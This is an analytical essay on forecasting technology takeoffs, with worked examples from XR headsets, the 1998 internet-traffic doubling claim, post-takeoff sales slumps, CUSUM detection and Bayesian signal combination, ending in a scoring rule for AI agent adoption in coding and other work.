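Headset shipments peaked at 11.2 million in 2021. In June 2025, IDC (2025) forecast 87% growth for 2026, enough to pass that peak. But the research firm Omdia counted only 1.9 million headsets and glasses in the first half of 2026, 39% fewer than a year earlier (ICT Business' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26*). IDC's count rose 5% in the second quarter, but only because growth in display glasses outweighed a fall in headsets (IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools*). Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (VR & AR) Market Share* attributes the decline to higher prices, few new products and a shortage of compelling uses.

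The definition of the category matters as much for headsets as for agents. Shipments of virtual-reality headsets fell 28% in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker*. Shipments in the wider category that includes smart glasses grew 44.4% in the same year (Ubrani and Llamas, 2026, *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*). Widening the category would have made a slump look like a near-takeoff.

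### Internet traffic "doubling every 100 days"

In April 1998 *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Commerce Department report (Margherio, Henry and colleagues), stated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated how much traffic the main American networks actually carried. The last column of the table projects traffic at the claimed rate from their 1996 estimate.

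| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | Traffic if it had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when the web first reached the public and traffic grew about a hundredfold. Traffic then went back to roughly doubling each year. Forecasters had seen such a spurt before, when the number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970. At that pace, the country would have had 200 billion modems by 2000.

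Anyone could have checked the claim in 1998. In *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, published that October, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) estimated that traffic was growing about 100% a year. They also noticed that an executive at WorldCom, which owned the large network operator UUNET, had said in one interview that its internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of its links was growing tenfold. Both could be true only if prices had fallen by about four-fifths or much of the new capacity was idle, and they found no sign that prices had fallen that much.

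The claim probably began as a measure of capacity. The Commerce Department's source was UUNET, and *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen) reports that, according to people familiar with the company, UUNET routinely counted capacity as traffic. Odlyzko traced the claim in a message quoted in *historical query concerning the Internet bubble* (Coluccio, 2010), and found that by 2000 UUNET's chief scientist was saying that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

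Adding capacity did not bring in much more traffic. When Britain's academic network doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. On a similar Swiss link, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year for almost five years while capacity grew by 165% (Odlyzko, *Internet growth*).

The builders made a second mistake, which was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of that network's bandwidth, according to Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*. Private company lines used 45% and grew 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and grew 10%. Four years of growth at those rates multiplies the total by four:

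0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4.0

Over the same four years, fibre capacity grew about 500-fold because builders laid five times as many miles and better equipment sent about a hundred times as much data down each fibre. Dreazen reports that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use afterwards, that bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, and that most long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy.

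### Slumps after a real takeoff

Even a technology that has taken off can go through a saddle, a temporary slump that looks like failure. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, found saddles in a third to a half of the consumer electronics cases they studied. Chandrasekaran and Tellis, in *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, looked for such slumps in 10 products across 19 countries. They counted a slump when sales fell for at least two years in a row, to 10% or more below the peak.

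| | All products | Kitchen and laundry | Information and entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slumps | 148 | 96 | 52 |
| Average years from takeoff to slump | 9 | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Average share of households owning the product | about 30% | 33% | 26% |
| Slumps that ended in recovery | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| Average years until recovery | 8 | 8.5 | 6.6 |

Chandrasekaran and Tellis found that slumps followed 95% of the takeoffs, with sales falling by 29% on average. Their results are closer to those of Goldenberg and colleagues than the 95% suggests. When Chandrasekaran and Tellis required a 20% fall and a full recovery, as Goldenberg and colleagues did in their strict definition, slumps followed 46% of the takeoffs.

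One explanation is that enthusiasts and ordinary buyers form two separate markets. Suppose enthusiasts buy 10 million units in one year, 5 million in the next and 2 million in the third, while ordinary buyers take 1 million, 3 million and 8 million. Total sales go from 11 million to 8 million and then 10 million, although ordinary buyers more than double their purchases every year. *Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006) fitted a model of this kind to seven products. The model accounted for the fall in sales of PCs, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. It produced only a delay for CD players and answering machines, and mobile phones had no clear slump.

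Software developers could be the enthusiasts in the market for agents. If coding use levelled off before other work took over, total token use could fall during a second takeoff, so an observer needs to track coding and other work separately.

The average adoption level at which slumps begin is a poor guide to when a slump will start. About 25% of American firms use AI, which is close to that average for information products. But Chandrasekaran and Tellis cite research in which mainstream buyers began to outnumber early ones at anywhere from 3% to 33% of the market, depending on the product. Their own model, which also used patents and recessions, missed the start of slumps in recent products by an average of 2.4 years.

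An investor can't tell at the time whether a slump is temporary. In this sample 81% of slumps ended in recovery, but the sample includes only products that had already taken off. Even if demand recovers, an investor could have to pay for an idle data centre for six to eight years.

### Cumulative sums: early alarms against false ones

A growth threshold judges one reading at a time, so an observer has to choose between a low threshold that noise can cross and a high one that misses gradual changes. Change-point tests combine several readings. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a common one for data that arrive month by month:

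new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − μ − k)

Here x is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for noise, usually half the change the observer wants to catch. The alarm goes off when the total passes a limit, h. Ordinary readings fall below μ + k and push the total back towards zero, while a run of readings slightly above μ + k adds up.

Suppose the number of users normally grows by 2% a month, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the observer sets k at 0.5 and h at 4. Growth over the next six months is 1.5%, 3.5%, 3%, 4%, 3% and 4.5%. The total goes 0, 1, 1.5, 3, 3.5 and 5.5, so the alarm goes off in the sixth month. A rule that required a single reading three standard deviations above normal would not have triggered, because growth never reached 5%.

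A standard approximation gives the average waiting times for monthly data when growth rises by one standard deviation.

| Limit (h) | Months to detect a real change | Time to a false alarm if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 years |
| 3 | 6 | 10 years |
| 4 | 8 | 28 years |
| 5 | 10 | 78 years |

Each step up in the limit delays the warning by two months and cuts false alarms to about a third. But an observer who tracks 20 unrelated series with a limit of 4 will still get a false alarm about every 17 months. Results on real series are worse than those in the table, because one month's noise often carries over into the next and a new technology has too short a history to estimate μ reliably.

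A cumulative sum would not have helped with 3D television, because shipments really did rise. The method can separate a change from noise, but it can't show whether the change will last. An observer needs different kinds of evidence to judge that.

### What a second signal adds

Suppose 10 of every 100 candidate technologies take off within the period, and a signal fires for 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It then fires for 8 successes and 18 failures, so the chance that a technology with one alarm takes off is 8 out of 26, or 31%.

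| Evidence | Successes that produce it | Failures that produce it | Chance of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal fires | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two independent signals fire | 6.4 | 3.6 | 64% |
| Two copies of one signal fire | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Two signals fire, and the second copies the first half the time | 7.2 | 10.8 | 40% |
| One signal fires and an independent one stays silent | 1.6 | 14.4 | 10% |

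Two signals are independent if, among the failures, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. The reports of the claim about internet traffic were far from independent. The Commerce Department, the telecoms regulator and stock analysts all repeated it, but Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both government reports. A reader who counted each report as new evidence would have become almost certain of something that one company had said. WorldCom's revenue was closer to an independent signal, and it was evidence against the claim.

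In the last row of the table, a signal that does not fire cancels one that does, so an observer who reports only the alarms will overestimate the chance of a takeoff.

These results also depend on the assumed base rate of 10%, the share of candidates that take off. If the base rate is 5%, a candidate has a 17% chance of taking off after one alarm and a 46% chance after two independent alarms. If it is 20%, the chances are 50% and 80%. Measuring the real base rate would require a list of promising technologies compiled before anyone knew which would succeed.

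### A rule for AI agents

The same arithmetic can combine the readings on agents. Takeoff here means that the share of organisations scaling agents in a given kind of work grows by at least 45% a year for two years, which slightly more than doubles it. The thresholds are illustrative. The 45% comes from the earlier tests, and 20% in six months is nearly the same annual rate, but the survey and reliability thresholds are guesses made after the late-2026 readings were known.

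| Group | Signal | Threshold | Coding | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Agent users (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 45% growth a year | fires: Claude Code users doubled in about six weeks | fires: Codex users up more than fivefold in six months |
| Money | Customers' bills (Ramp) | 45% growth a year | fires: tokens up 37% in four weeks | fires: customer service up from 0.8% to 13.3% of spending in four months |
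| Money | Model makers' revenue (Anthropic) | 45% growth a year | fires: nearly twelvefold | no separate figure |
| Money | Rents for Nvidia's B200 chip | 20% rise in six months | fires: 28% | no separate figure |
| Survey | Organisations scaling agents in that work (McKinsey) | 15% of organisations | fires: about 20% | silent: 12% at most |
| Reliability | Length of real tasks that agents finish (estimated from OpenAI's figures) | coding: 2 hours at 50% success; other work: 1 hour at 80% | fires: 2.2 hours | silent: 16 minutes |

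The three money signals (bills, revenue and chip rents) count as one signal, because spending is so concentrated that a few hundred heavy users could move all three together. The combined signal fires if most of its available readings do.

The rule leaves out suppliers' capital spending because investment can attract more investment even when demand hasn't changed. In the theoretical model in *Toward a new AI winter* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026), investment rises with both supply and demand, supply rises with investment, and too much investment produces booms and busts. The model doesn't estimate how likely a bust in AI is, but it is a reason not to treat a construction boom as separate evidence of demand.

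The rule's score starts at odds of 1 to 9, the 10% base rate. Each group of signals that fires multiplies the odds by 4, and each silent group divides them by 4. All four groups fire for coding, which gives odds of 256 to 9, or 97%. For other work, two groups fire and two are silent, so the chance stays at 10%. Counting only the groups that fired would give 64%.

The coding result tests the rule more than it forecasts a turning point, because AI adoption in software has probably already taken off. The next table shows the effect of changing one choice at a time.

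| Change to the rule | Coding | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 10% |
| Survey threshold of 10% | 97% | 64% |
| Survey threshold of 25% | 64% | 10% |
| Reliability threshold for other work of 15 minutes | 97% | 64% |
| Survey left out | 88% | 31% |
| Use and money counted as one group | 88% | 3% |
| Signals fire for 60% of successes and 30% of failures | 64% | 13% |
| Base rate of 30% | 99% | 30% |

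Coding never falls below 64%, but other work ranges from 3% to 64%. Lowering both the survey and reliability thresholds would raise other work to 97%, so its result depends mostly on two weak readings. The reliability figure comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents, which may be a poor guide to how agents handle contracts or invoices. The survey ran in May and June, so it would miss a takeoff that began in the autumn. There is a good case for leaving the survey out, which gives 31% for other work.

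Counting use and money as one group is also reasonable, because new users of agents generate many of the billed tokens. But the billing data come from customers and the user counts come from suppliers, so a supplier that inflated its user numbers would not raise the billing figures.

A fair test of the rule would fix these thresholds now and apply them to readings nobody has seen yet. A change of definition should count as a missing reading, so a supplier can't set off the alarm by putting a new product in the agent category.

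Acting on the result is worthwhile when

chance of takeoff ÷ chance of no takeoff > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed takeoff

A data-centre builder that would lose three times as much from a false alarm as from a missed takeoff should wait until the probability of a takeoff reaches 75%. A government should act at 25% if a missed takeoff would do it three times as much harm as a false alarm. Under the original rule, neither would act yet on agents outside coding. If the survey were left out, only the government would act.
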